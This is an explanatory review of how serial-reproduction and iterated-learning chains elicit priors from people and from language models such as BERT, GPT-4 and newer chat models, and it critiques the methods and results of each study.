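Types I and II were the most popular, as expected. But a single Type VI species was about as popular as a single Type II species and far more popular than any species with an exception, although Type VI was supposed to be the hardest to learn. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because people in the older experiments had to remember the examples, whereas here the examples and all the possible answers were on the screen, where the symmetry of Type VI is easy to see. If so, the "prior" depends on the task as well as the person.

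The fitted model predicted the share of each type at each step with a correlation of 0.997. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers estimated the prior from the same choices that the model then predicted, and they dropped 48 of the 117 participants because their choices looked random under that model. A second experiment provided a more independent check. Its 73 participants, of whom the analysis kept 64, saw three members of each species instead of two, which left only five possible answers. As the theory predicts, the extra data slowed the chains down. They had not fully settled after ten steps, but the estimated prior was similar, with 65.1% on Type I.

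### Word frequencies and coin flips

Reali and Griffiths provide the clearest example of a chain revealing something that single answers don't show. They showed 30 students six unfamiliar objects, ten times each. Every object had two invented names, which appeared in splits ranging from 10–0 to 5–5. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average they stayed close to the proportions they had seen. If a name had appeared three times, for example, they chose it about 3.6 times. Only six students stuck to one name for every object, so people seemed to have little desire for consistency.

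Another 50 students did the same task in ten chains of five, with each student's choices setting the proportions for the next. By the fourth student, every object in every chain had only one name. The best-fitting prior was Beta(0.026, 0.026), meaning that a learner expects almost every object to have a single name but doesn't favor any particular name. A model in which learners sample from the posterior also predicted the students' choices better than one in which they choose its most probable value.

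Even so, sampling from such a prior doesn't explain how quickly the names became regular. When an object's two names start with five uses each, even the most extreme symmetric beta prior leaves at least a 45% chance that both are still in use after four students. All ten such objects had lost a name by then, which would happen less than 0.3% of the time under this model. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model treats each object separately, while the students learned six at once. A student who notices that several objects have only one name may apply that pattern to the rest. Reali and Griffiths mention that students might form such expectations about the language as a whole.

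To test whether chains of this kind make anything regular, Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains of five people using coin flips, about which most people's expectations are well known. The first person in each chain saw nine heads and one tail or the reverse, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. Each person then predicted ten more flips, and those predictions became the flips that the next person saw. Nine of the ten chains moved back toward an even split.

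In the tenth chain, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, and everyone after that continued to make extreme predictions. They may have concluded, correctly, that something was wrong with the coin. A prior with 95% of its weight on nearly fair coins and 5% on strongly biased ones fitted the ten chains better than a single beta distribution did. A chain can therefore spend its whole length in a part of the prior that has little weight. An experimenter who had run only the tenth chain would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what people expect of coins.

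### Everyday quantities and causes

Some priors can be compared with real-world data. Lewandowsky and colleagues asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana to predict totals from partial information, such as a man's age at death from his current age, or a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. Each person answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, with all the questions shuffled together. A program generated the number in each new question from the person's last answer about that quantity, as in the GPT-4 lifespan chain.

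The chains started from five widely different values, such as ages from 18 to 96. After one to four answers, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the starting value. But with about seven people per starting value and a strict statistical threshold, the test could have missed sizeable differences.

The researchers then pooled the last ten answers from each chain and compared them with real distributions for six of the quantities. The distributions of answers varied greatly between quantities and often resembled the real ones. This rules out fatigue as the main explanation, because tired people drifting toward easy answers should have given similar distributions for every quantity. However, people misjudged how widely film earnings and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns vary, and their answers for film running times and cake baking times formed distributions with the wrong shape.

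Lewandowsky and colleagues also calculated what a Bayesian with the correct prior would have answered to the particular questions each person saw. The agreement with people's answers then looked much better, with an average r² of 0.93. Some of that agreement results from the design, because the numbers in the questions came from the person's own earlier answers. Someone who overestimated film earnings would have seen larger numbers, and the Bayesian model would have predicted larger totals.

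The chains gave stronger evidence against a rival theory, in which each person remembers only a couple of examples and answers with the smallest one above the number in the question. Averaged over many people, such answers can look Bayesian, but in a chain each person's answers would soon stop changing. Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 84 will eventually answer 70, after which the program shows only ages up to 70, so the answer stays at 70. Most people's answers kept changing. For film earnings, 34 of the 35 people still gave higher predictions for higher numbers in the second half of the chain. The evidence was less clear for film running times, where 16 people showed no such rise, but a Bayesian's answers would also be nearly flat there.

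Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that neither the prior nor the way people turn it into answers can be observed on its own. They can conclude only that people behaved as if they had roughly the right prior and sampled from the posterior, because a different prior combined with a different way of answering might have produced the same chains. The comparison also assumes that people's expectations are accurate. If everyone had the same false belief about pharaohs, a chain that recovered it perfectly would look like a failure.

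Nobody knows how strong causes are in general, so a prior on causal strength can't be checked against the true distribution. *Estimating human priors on causal strength* reports chains in which people judged how strongly one thing caused another, and their judgments generated the data for their next trials. The resulting prior was quite different from those that theorists had proposed. To test the priors, the researchers gave each one to a Bayesian model and compared the model's predictions with people's judgments of causal strength. This check is useful wherever the true prior is unknown, because a prior that describes only its own chain should predict other judgments poorly. Yeung and Griffiths (2015) returned to the question in a longer study, *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*.

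### Stereotypes

Yoshihisa Kashima's *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives* (2000) examined how a story changed as it was retold along chains of people. Some of its details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. People early in the chains tended to keep the contradicting details, perhaps because they were surprising, but by the end the stereotypical details had survived better. Studying only the first retelling would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

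Kashima's participants already knew the stereotypes. In *The Spontaneous Formation of Stereotypes via Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2014), Martin and colleagues tested whether new stereotypes could form, using imaginary creatures with randomly assigned traits. As people learned the traits and passed them on, the descriptions became simpler, and creatures that looked alike came to share traits. Later participants found the descriptions easier to learn and could guess the traits of creatures they had never seen.

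No one could have had an opinion about these creatures beforehand. People came to the task ready to group things by appearance, and chance largely decided which trait went with which group. So if a single chain ends with the belief that blue creatures are rude, that belief need not have been anyone's prior. Many chains with different starting points would all have to end with that belief to suggest that people expected it from the outset.

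Uddenberg, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated learning reveals stereotypes of facial trustworthiness that propagate in the absence of evidence*, started chains with different relationships between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthily they behaved. In some chains, the first person saw trustworthy faces paired with trustworthy behaviour. In others, the relationship was reversed, nonlinear or random. The chains moved toward a positive relationship, even when looks and behaviour had been unrelated at the start.

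The stereotype can therefore spread without evidence. It is harder to say how much of the effect is specific to faces. The stereotype is a positive linear relationship between looks and behaviour, and people also moved toward positive linear relationships when they matched the lengths of meaningless bars. To measure the stereotype's own contribution, a researcher would have to compare these chains with similar chains about a feature on which people have no opinion.

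### Memory, individual differences and the audience

*Structured Visuospatial Representations Revealed through Serial Reproduction*, by Wang, Lew and colleagues, directly tested what memory contributes. Participants studied 15 randomly placed dots for ten seconds and then tried to put them back from memory. The researchers ran 100 chains of 20 people, with ten chains starting from each of ten patterns. In a second set of chains, the dots people were copying stayed in view during the task.

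The remembered dots moved together into compact groups, while the copied dots spread out very slightly. Errors from one person to the next also shrank along the memory chains, so the patterns were becoming easier to remember. But each chain seemed to settle into its own arrangement, and the chains shared only general features such as compactness and clustering.

Griffiths and Kalish define a prior broadly enough to include whatever makes a pattern easy to remember. But people who remember dots in clusters don't necessarily expect to see dots in clusters. Similarly, Bartlett's owl may have become a cat because cats are easier to draw and remember. A language model with the whole text in its prompt is like the people who could still see the dots, so memory may not bias its chains.

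People also differ, and Wang and colleagues argue that a chain brings out only the biases that its members share. A bias that pushes one person's dots to the left and another's to the right tends to cancel out. Chains within one person, like those for fish and everyday quantities, avoid this problem, but people can change during the experiment. In *Uncovering visual priors in spatial memory using serial reproduction*, Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2017) had people remember the position of a single dot inside a shape. Over ten steps, 400 dots scattered evenly in a circle gathered into four clusters, one in each quarter. In the chains with a triangle, people also changed as they worked through their trials, giving answers closer to the final clusters.

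The rules of an experiment can also affect where its chains end up. Langlois and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate answers and discarded any that missed the dot by more than 8% of the shape's width or height. This cutoff keeps careless answers out of the chain but also removes large errors caused by a strong expectation, so the clusters might have looked different without it.

Finally, people who know that someone will read their answer may try to be understood. They might explain a strange event, leave out a confusing detail, or always call an object by the same name. The result would reflect what they think the audience expects, which may differ from what they expect themselves. The experiments with bars and with remembered dots reduced this influence by not telling participants that their answers would go to anyone else. This influence is harder to remove when people retell stories,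 because they normally tell a story to someone.

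## Sampling sentences from BERT and categories from GPT models

Researchers who run chains with people rarely have a full record of what those people have read or seen, but such a record exists for some language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books called BookCorpus. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) drew thousands of sentences from BERT and compared them with that text in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, an early use of the method to study a language model. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the same check is rarely possible with a chat model because developers seldom publish the training text.

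### Filling in one hidden word at a time

BERT learned to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. Given a sentence with a gap, it returns a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that could fill the gap. It doesn't directly give the probability of a whole sentence.

A serial reproduction chain can sample sentences from BERT. A program hides one word in a sentence, draws a replacement from BERT's probabilities, then repeats this with another word in the new sentence. In iterated learning terms, the full sentence is the hypothesis and the sentence with a gap is the data. If BERT's probabilities are the posteriors implied by some prior over sentences, the chain converges to that prior.

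However, BERT's probabilities may not follow from any single prior. Imagine a language whose only words are "yes" and "no" and whose sentences all have two words. Suppose a model matches the second word 90% of the time when it fills in the first, but matches the first word only 10% of the time when it fills in the second. No distribution over sentences fits both, because the two words would have to be the same in 90% of sentences and also in only 10%.

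*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why this can happen. A distribution over the four possible sentences has three free numbers, since the four probabilities must sum to one. A left-to-right model like GPT sets exactly three, but a gap-filling model sets four, one for each combination of gap and neighbouring word, so they can conflict. For an 11-word sentence in a real language, a gap-filling model sets about 11 times as many numbers as a single distribution needs.

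Young and colleagues also measured the conflicts in RoBERTa, a later model with the same design as BERT. They took sets of word pairs such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" and calculated one of the model's probabilities from the other seven. Across 7,431 sets, the calculated probability typically differed from the model's actual one by more than a factor of two.

### Why the program picks the word at random

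When the probabilities conflict, the result can depend on the order in which the program replaces the words. In the yes–no language, if the program alternates between the two positions, the words match 90% of the time just after it replaces the first word and 10% of the time just after it replaces the second. If it instead picks a position at random at each step, the share of matching sentences settles at 50%.

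Yamakoshi and colleagues chose positions at random, relying on a theorem from *Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (Bengio, Thibodeau-Laufer and colleagues, 2013). A chain built this way can have a single stationary distribution even when the probabilities conflict with one another. If the probabilities approach the true ones as the training data grow, the stationary distribution approaches the true distribution of the text.

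But 50% matches neither of the model's tendencies. When a model's probabilities conflict, the chain ends at a compromise between them, and calling that compromise the model's prior is a choice of definition. Young and colleagues object that research of this kind assumes the probabilities are consistent. This objection is not quite fair to Yamakoshi and colleagues, who acknowledge the conflicts but cite earlier work that found them negligible in similar networks. The RoBERTa measurements suggest that they are not negligible here.

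Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, derive a bound for chains that pick positions at random. It implies that the stationary distribution, although a compromise, predicts hidden words in real text at least as well, on average, as the probabilities that drive the chain. The stationary distribution could still get the proportions of whole sentences wrong. If half of a language's sentences were "yes yes" and half were "no no", a distribution with 90% "yes yes" and 10% "no no" would still predict each word perfectly from the other.

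### Running the chain

In one of the paper's examples, "food was running short, and winters were colder" becomes "time was running short" and then "time was running out", with the rest unchanged. Since each step replaces at most one word, early sentences resemble the starting one. Yamakoshi and colleagues counted in epochs, each with as many replacements as the sentence has tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded the first 1,000 epochs, or about 11,000 replacements for an 11-token sentence, then kept one sentence every 500 epochs so that the samples would be nearly independent.

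A chain can get stuck on a phrase like "Papua New Guinea". Any two of its words make the third almost certain, so replacing one word at a time rarely breaks the phrase up. Some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 epochs, so the researchers gave each chain a 0.001 chance per epoch of restarting from a row of gaps.

With the restarts, a run lasts 1,000 epochs on average, so sentences that take much longer to reach will be rarer than the theorem implies.

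### Comparing the samples with the training text

Yamakoshi and colleagues collected 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens from their chains and another 5,000 from a competing sampler in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021). The competing sampler proposes replacements in the same way, but accepts or rejects each one using a score for the whole sentence, which is the sum of the log probabilities BERT assigns to each word given all the others.

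The researchers then ranked words by how often they appeared. The ranking from their chains correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in the training text, compared with 0.48 for the rival method. Many rare words appeared only once in the samples, which makes their ranks unreliable. Among words that appeared more than ten times, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.65.

Compared with the training text, the chains produced slightly more nouns and fewer verbs and prepositions. They also produced more compound nouns and slightly simpler sentence structures. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that BERT's prior may lean towards simple noun phrases. The sampling method could also have contributed, because chains have trouble leaving names and compounds. The word counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

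To find out whether such differences matter to readers, the researchers recruited 1,016 fluent English speakers to rate 4,040 sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Most people rated 25 sentences each, and each sentence received about seven ratings. The regression in the paper gives these averages:

| Source of the sentences | Short (about 11 tokens) | Medium (21) | Long (37) |
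|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| BERT, random-position chain | 67 | 57 | 53 |
| BERT, rival sampler | 53 | 35 | 26 |
| Older neural network (LSTM) | 39 | – | – |
| Model of five-word sequences | 13 | – | – |

The two BERT samplers use the same model, so the difference between them comes entirely from the method. The problem seems to be the competing sampler's whole-sentence score. The sentences with the best scores were often repetitive, and real Wikipedia sentences tended to score worse than sampled ones, even though people found the Wikipedia sentences more natural.

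BERT's sentences were rated less natural than Wikipedia's, especially when long. One reads, "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Counts of word types and grammatical relations explained only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Adding each sentence's source, BERT or Wikipedia, to these counts improved the predictions, so BERT's sentences had faults that the counts didn't measure.

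All of this applies only to sentences of a fixed length, because a BERT chain never adds or removes a token.

### Tracing a category through choices

A GPT model can write sentences from left to right, so it needs no chain to produce them. It is harder to find out what a word like "strawberry" covers for the model. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) studied which colours GPT-4 associated with chocolate, lemons, strawberries, grass, eggshells and lavender, using a method that psychologists had developed for studying people.

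GPT-4 received each colour as three numbers, for hue, saturation and lightness. At each step, a program took the current colour, x, and proposed another, x′. It then showed GPT-4 the two colours in random order and asked which better matched the object. GPT-4's choice became the current colour. Nine times in ten, x′ was close to x, typically differing by five or six units on each scale. Otherwise x′ could be any colour, which let the chain make large jumps.

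The chain samples from the category if GPT-4 chooses the new colour with probability

A(x′ | x, c) = p(x′ | c) / [p(x′ | c) + p(x | c)],

where c is the object and p(x | c) is the probability of colour x for that object. This is the Barker acceptance rule. The program must also be as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′. Suppose a certain red is three times as probable for strawberries as a certain pink. GPT-4 should choose the red three times in four. Moves from pink to red are then three times as likely as moves back, so the chain spends three times as long at the red.

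The result depends on how decisively the model chooses. If GPT-4 chose the red nine times in ten, the chain would spend nine times as long at the red as at the pink, and the category would look narrower. If it always chose the red, the chain would never move directly back to the pink. A narrow category and decisive choices therefore look the same in the samples, just as a strong prior and maximizing can look the same in a chain of learners.

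The program generates every candidate colour, and GPT-4 only answers "A" or "B". Unlike a participant in a reproduction chain, it never recreates a colour or infers something from noisy data. The experimenter must also name the category in advance. A better match isn't necessarily a more common colour. GPT-4 might choose a perfect red over every other colour as a match for "strawberry" even if most real strawberries are duller.

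### Comparing GPT-4's colours with people's

Zhu and colleagues compared the choice chain with three other methods, running four chains of 500 steps each. Their human data came from *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues, 2020), in which participants used a slider to adjust one number of a colour at a time. The table shows the distances averaged over the six objects, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

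| Method | GPT-4's task | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Give a colour for the object | 0.96 |
| Direct sampling | Say whether a random colour matches | 0.96 |
| Choice chain | Choose between two colours | 0.91 |
| Gibbs sampling | Fill in one missing number | 0.95 |

The choice chain came closest for four of the six objects, although it converged more slowly than Gibbs sampling, which usually settled within ten steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two chain methods clearly beat the other two. The averages support this only for the choice chain, and even its distance is close to the maximum.

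Part of that distance comes from the measurement. The researchers divided the colour space into 1,800 cells, and a chain of 500 steps can visit at most 500 of them. Two short chains from the same distribution could therefore look quite different. The human data also came from averages of five people's answers, which vary less than individual answers.

People are also an imperfect standard, because GPT-4's idea of lavender may differ from theirs. Yamakoshi and colleagues could compare BERT's sentences with its training text, but Zhu and colleagues had nothing comparable for GPT-4.

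### Newer choice chains

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, applied repeated choice to images. They first reran the colour test with Qwen3-VL, showing it coloured tiles instead of numbers. For all eight words they tried, the chains settled on the expected colours, such as yellow for "lemon".

They then had four models choose between generated pictures that differed along one of ten visual features. Averaged over the models, glasses were the strongest cue for an intelligent face and a smile for a trustworthy one. All four models also tended to move away from a feature labelled "East Asian" when choosing attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking faces. But software had assigned that label, and its second-ranked label was "bloodshot eyes", so the feature may have changed other things besides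 apparent ethnicity.

Asking the models to rate pictures directly gave flatter results than the chains did, but Cherep and colleagues caution that a more concentrated result can still be wrong. Some chains failed to converge. On artworks, Gemini 3 Flash accepted only about 7% of the proposed changes, and more than half of its feature estimates still differed substantially between chains after 2,000 steps. The researchers suggest that its preferences may be more decisive, which would make it less likely to accept a random change.

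GPT-style models can also give conflicting probabilities, as BERT does. A left-to-right model assigns consistent probabilities to sequences of words, but its answer about a cat's age may depend on whether the prompt mentions the breed or the coat first. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) let a model revise one answer at a time, given all the others in random order. As with BERT, the chain settles on a compromise between the conflicting probabilities.

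The compromise can be more accurate than the model's first attempt. Choi and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as a chat assistant, label solutions to school maths problems as correct or incorrect, 64 at a time. Repeated revision raised its accuracy from 79% to 89%. In a simpler test, they asked both the base and chat versions for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. Revision brought the base model's numbers much closer to an even spread, but the chat version kept some of its bias towards certain numbers.

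## Chains of numerical estimates with GPT-4

Chains that pass on numbers are easier to check than chains of sentences or colours, because psychologists have already run many of them with people. Zhu and Griffiths repeated three kinds with GPT-4: judgments of causal strength, coin flips and six everyday quantities. They then used the same procedure to estimate the dates of three future events, which GPT-4 tended not to give when asked directly. They used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

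### The procedure

For each quantity, a program ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1. In the lifespan chains, it drew the man's first age uniformly between 1 and 150, and each later age uniformly between 1 and GPT-4's previous answer. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 in the prompt to answer with a single number because they wanted a quick, intuitive answer. The final answers from all 100 chains make up the estimated prior.

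The published paper illustrates part of a chain with these numbers:

| Man's age in the prompt | Model's answer | Range for the next age | Next age drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 1 to 65 | 51 |
| 51 | 78 | 1 to 78 | 32 |
| 32 | 89 | 1 to 89 | 11 |

The answer for the man of 32 is 24 years higher than the answer for the man of 20, although their ages give almost the same information about when they will die. Posterior sampling should produce this kind of scatter.

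The answers to any one prompt don't follow the prior exactly. In the earlier example, with a prior of 1/4 on death at 60 and 3/4 on death at 90, the learner answers "60" a third of the time for a man of 45 and never for a man of 75. Once the chain has settled, the program draws an age of 60 or less three-quarters of the time, so the overall share of "60" is 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/4. The program has to draw ages in the right proportions for the combined answers to match the prior.

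A hundred final answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. If 20% of them fall in some range, the true share could be eight percentage points higher or lower.

### Six everyday quantities

Zhu and Griffiths used the same uniform likelihood for the other five everyday quantities as for lifespans, with ranges that began at 0, or at 1 for lines of poetry. To estimate when the chains had settled, they used a Mann–Whitney test, which detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another.

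| Quantity | What the prompt supplied | Starting value | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's lifespan | His current age | 150 years | 2 |
| Baking time of a cake | Minutes on the oven timer | 120 minutes | 3 |
| Running time of a film | Minutes already watched | 800 minutes | 5 |
| Reign of a pharaoh | Years already in power | 100 years | 8 |
| Length of a poem | Line number of a friend's favourite line | 200 lines | 10 |
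| Total earnings of a film | Earnings so far | $3 billion | 11 |

The differences in speed are plausible. A boy of 5 and a man of 45 can expect to reach similar ages, so the starting value soon has little effect on a lifespan chain. But a film that has earned $500 million will earn far more in total than one that has earned $5 million, so each answer about films depends more on the previous one. If a model just doubled the earnings in the prompt, the average answer would stay at its starting value, because the program shows the model half of its last answer on average. The film chains settled only one step before the end, which leaves little data to confirm that they had settled.

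Lewandowsky and colleagues had published their human results only as figures, so Zhu and Griffiths compared them with GPT-4's distributions by eye. They found that the most common answers matched for all six quantities. In the published version, they add that GPT-4's priors were often less variable than people's. This could mean that GPT-4 had narrower expectations, or that its answers varied less than posterior samples should.

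People and GPT-4 differed most clearly on the length of pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate them, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Both experiments drew the next number in the same way, so the procedure alone can't explain the answers, which is mildly reassuring about the method.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that researchers could use a language model's priors as a first guess at human priors that nobody has measured. The pharaoh result also limits this use, because using the model's prior for pharaohs would have left out the mistake that makes the human prior interesting.

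Zhu and Griffiths didn't test whether these six priors predict GPT-4's other answers, on the grounds that the posterior depends only on the prior when the likelihood is uniform. But that dependence would make a test straightforward. They could have used the prior for film earnings to calculate what a Bayesian would predict for a film that has earned $10 million so far, then compared that prediction with new answers from GPT-4.

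### Coin flips

In the coin chains, GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The program used that prediction as the percentage chance of heads for ten new simulated flips, so the likelihood was binomial. The chains started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads.

GPT-4's predictions gradually spread out until most were close to 0 or 100 heads. Taken as a prior, this means that GPT-4 expects most coins to land the same way nearly every time. (The paper nevertheless lists these chains as having settled after one step.)

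Zhu and Griffiths write that this prior matches human ones. They compare it with the chains in which people learned names for unfamiliar objects, and with how often phrases for different probabilities appear in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Neither comparison involves coins. GPT-4 thus treated coins much as people treat new words, whereas people's coin chains had mostly moved back toward an even split.

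The prompt may have contributed, since it told GPT-4 that its task was to "evaluate the bias in a coin". *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* points out that a model would also drift to the extremes if it repeated the proportion of heads it had just seen. The shape alone is therefore weak evidence of a prior.

### Causal strength and a test on new judgments

The causal chains were about a protein that might switch on a gene. The two unknown strengths were w₀, the chance that background factors switch the gene on without the protein, and w₁, the chance that the protein switches it on.

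GPT-4 was given the number of DNA fragments with the gene switched on in a sample of 16 not exposed to the protein and in another sample of 16 exposed to it. It then estimated how many of 100 unexposed fragments would have the gene on, which gives w₀. It also estimated, for 100 fragments with the gene off, in how many the protein would turn it on, which gives w₁.

To generate the next data, the program assumed that the background and the protein act independently. An exposed fragment has the gene on unless both fail, so

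p(on | protein) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁).

This likelihood is called noisy-OR. With w₀ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.7, the gene is on in 79% of exposed fragments and 30% of unexposed ones, so a typical prompt would report about 13 and 5 out of 16. In a second set of chains, the protein could only switch the gene off. The corresponding likelihood, noisy-AND-NOT, is

p(on | protein) = w₀(1 − w₁),

which gives 9% for the same strengths.

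Zhu and Griffiths started 25 chains from each combination of 0.3 and 0.7 for the two strengths. The chains settled after seven steps for generative causes, which produce an effect, and after eight for preventive ones. By eye, the results resembled those of Yeung and Griffiths, who found that people expect the cause in question to be strong but have no particular expectation about the background. The resemblance also held for four other generative cover stories, including one about music that makes dogs wag their tails.

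This was the only task in which Zhu and Griffiths checked an elicited prior against other answers from GPT-4. They collected new causal judgments for every combination of groups of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. They then gave three priors to a Bayesian model and compared its predictions with GPT-4's answers.

One prior came from the chains, and another was uniform. The third, called "sparse and strong", assumes that a single cause does nearly all the work. For generative causes it is proportional to

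e^(−5(w₀ + 1 − w₁)) + e^(−5(1 − w₀ + w₁)),

so a protein that always works, with no background effect, is about 74 times as probable as a protein and background that each work half the time.

| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Prior from the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative causes: error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Generative causes: correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Preventive causes: error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
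| Preventive causes: correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The error is the root-mean-square deviation, so 0.19 corresponds to a typical miss of about 19 fragments in 100. For generative causes, the prior from the chains did best on both measures. For preventive causes, its predictions correlated more strongly with GPT-4's answers than those from the other priors, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller error.

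Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's prior. Their support for this is weak: a lead of 0.02 in one case and a deficit of 0.01 in the other, with no margins of error. The test clearly counts against the sparse and strong prior, which did worst throughout.

The test may also understate the differences between the priors. The Bayesian model predicted the mean of the posterior, but a learner that samples from the posterior gives answers scattered around that mean. For example, if a learner with a flat prior sees the gene on in 8 of 16 unexposed fragments, its sampled estimates of w₀ have a standard deviation of about 0.11. This scatter adds to the error of every prior, including the correct one, and makes the priors look more alike.

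### Dates for future events

Each step in a chain must pass a quantity to the next, so the method doesn't work for questions like who will win an election. Zhu and Griffiths therefore chose three events with a natural earlier stage. Their prompts asked when AI would surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reached human level by a given year, when carbon emissions would reach zero if all energy was renewable by a given year, and when people would colonise Mars if they could colonise the Moon by a given year.

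The program drew the year of the first stage uniformly at random between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer for the second stage. If GPT-4 answered 2060 for superhuman AI, the next prompt might include the assumption that human-level AI arrives by 2037. All chains started from the year 2200.

| Event | Steps to settle | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | 5 | 2042 |
| Zero carbon emissions | 5 | 2045 |
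| Mars colony | 9 | 2050 |

These dates are outputs of a 2024 model and should not be read as forecasts. For comparison, Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2023 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2047. In the same survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4's answers reflect a prior over the dates themselves. A model with no information about when superhuman AI would arrive could always add nine or ten years to the date in the prompt, and its chains would also settle at a median of about 2042. This is because the draws begin in 2024 and the median settles at that year plus nearly twice the gap. For the Mars colony, a gap of about 14 years would give 2050. Changing the earliest year from 2024 to 2034 would help distinguish a fixed gap from a prior over dates. A model that only adds a fixed gap would shift all its dates ten years later,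 while a Bayesian with a fixed prior on the date would mostly just stop giving answers before 2034.

In the lifespan chains, drawing the man's age uniformly is a reasonable way to model meeting him at a random point in his life. There is no similar reason to treat human-level AI as equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI. Zhu and Griffiths chose the uniform rule to assume as little as possible about how the two stages are related, but a model's prior may well place them close together.

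### The same chains on other models

*Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), a blog post published the same month as the original preprint, repeated the cake experiment. One chain with GPT-4o, starting from 120 minutes, gave these answers:

80, 75, 60, 45, 30, 40, 30, 30, 45, 60, 30, 45.

The chain reached ordinary baking times within five steps and then moved among them. Across 100 chains, GPT-4o's final answers clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo came closer to the single peak at 30 that Zhu and Griffiths had found. Both models received the same prompt, so "GPT-4's prior" for cakes depends on the version. Fourteen of the 100 GPT-4o chains failed to return a whole number, as did all 100 chains with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

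The post also asked GPT-4o directly, using the same prompt without a timer reading. The answers were distributed quite differently from those of the chains, and asking 1,200 times instead of 100 made no difference. The theory predicts that the two distributions should match, because a Bayesian learner with no data should answer from its prior. Perhaps mentioning a timer shifts GPT-4o's answers toward a different kind of cake, or perhaps GPT-4o doesn't combine the timer reading with a prior in the way the theory assumes.

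*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* tests more models with the original prompts for lifespans and coins. The lifespan result held up well, with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all converging to similar distributions whatever the starting age.

The coin result varied across models. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around an even split, closer to people's chains. Llama 3.1 70B leaned toward few heads. GPT-4o ended at almost all heads, and the small model Gemma 2 2B ended at the opposite extreme. Only GPT-4o mini had chains that ended at both extremes, and their chance of ending at all heads depended on how many heads the model saw at the start.

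### Trust between strangers

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ran the largest extension so far in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, which applies the method to a social quantity, trustworthiness. They ran chains on 20 newer models between November 2025 and January 2026. The chains are based on the Trust Game, in which player A sends some money to player B, the experimenter triples it, and B decides how much to return.

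Each prompt described five past games, in which A had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The model predicted what fraction of the money the next player B would return. The program then generated five new games in which B returned each dollar independently, with a probability equal to the model's prediction. Each model had 270 chains of 30 steps, with starting fractions from 0.1 to 0.9.

Player B receives $75 across the five games, so each prompt is equivalent to 75 coin flips. By the formula for proportions, a learner with a flat prior would still keep 45% of the starting value's influence after 30 steps. In earlier studies, people returned 37% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A learner whose prior matched this behaviour would keep about 0.2% of the starting value's influence after 30 steps. Yan and colleagues report that every model's chains settled, typically within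 20 steps.

GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that player B would return less than people do. Yan and colleagues describe the model's answer as the mean of its posterior, but the theorem requires a random sample. If a model with the human distribution as its prior always gave the posterior mean, its chains would end with a standard deviation of about 8 points instead of 11.

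To test the elicited prior, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play as player B after seeing one past game. A Bayesian model with the elicited prior predicted its decisions with an error of 0.119, compared with 0.161 for a uniform prior. This test is more demanding than the one with genes because the chains elicited predictions of what other people would return, while here GPT-4.1 had to decide for itself. But using the human distribution as the prior gave an error of 0.127, which is nearly as low. Most of the improvement over the uniform prior therefore comes from features that GPT-4.1 shares with people, which a researcher could have taken from the human distribution without running a chain.

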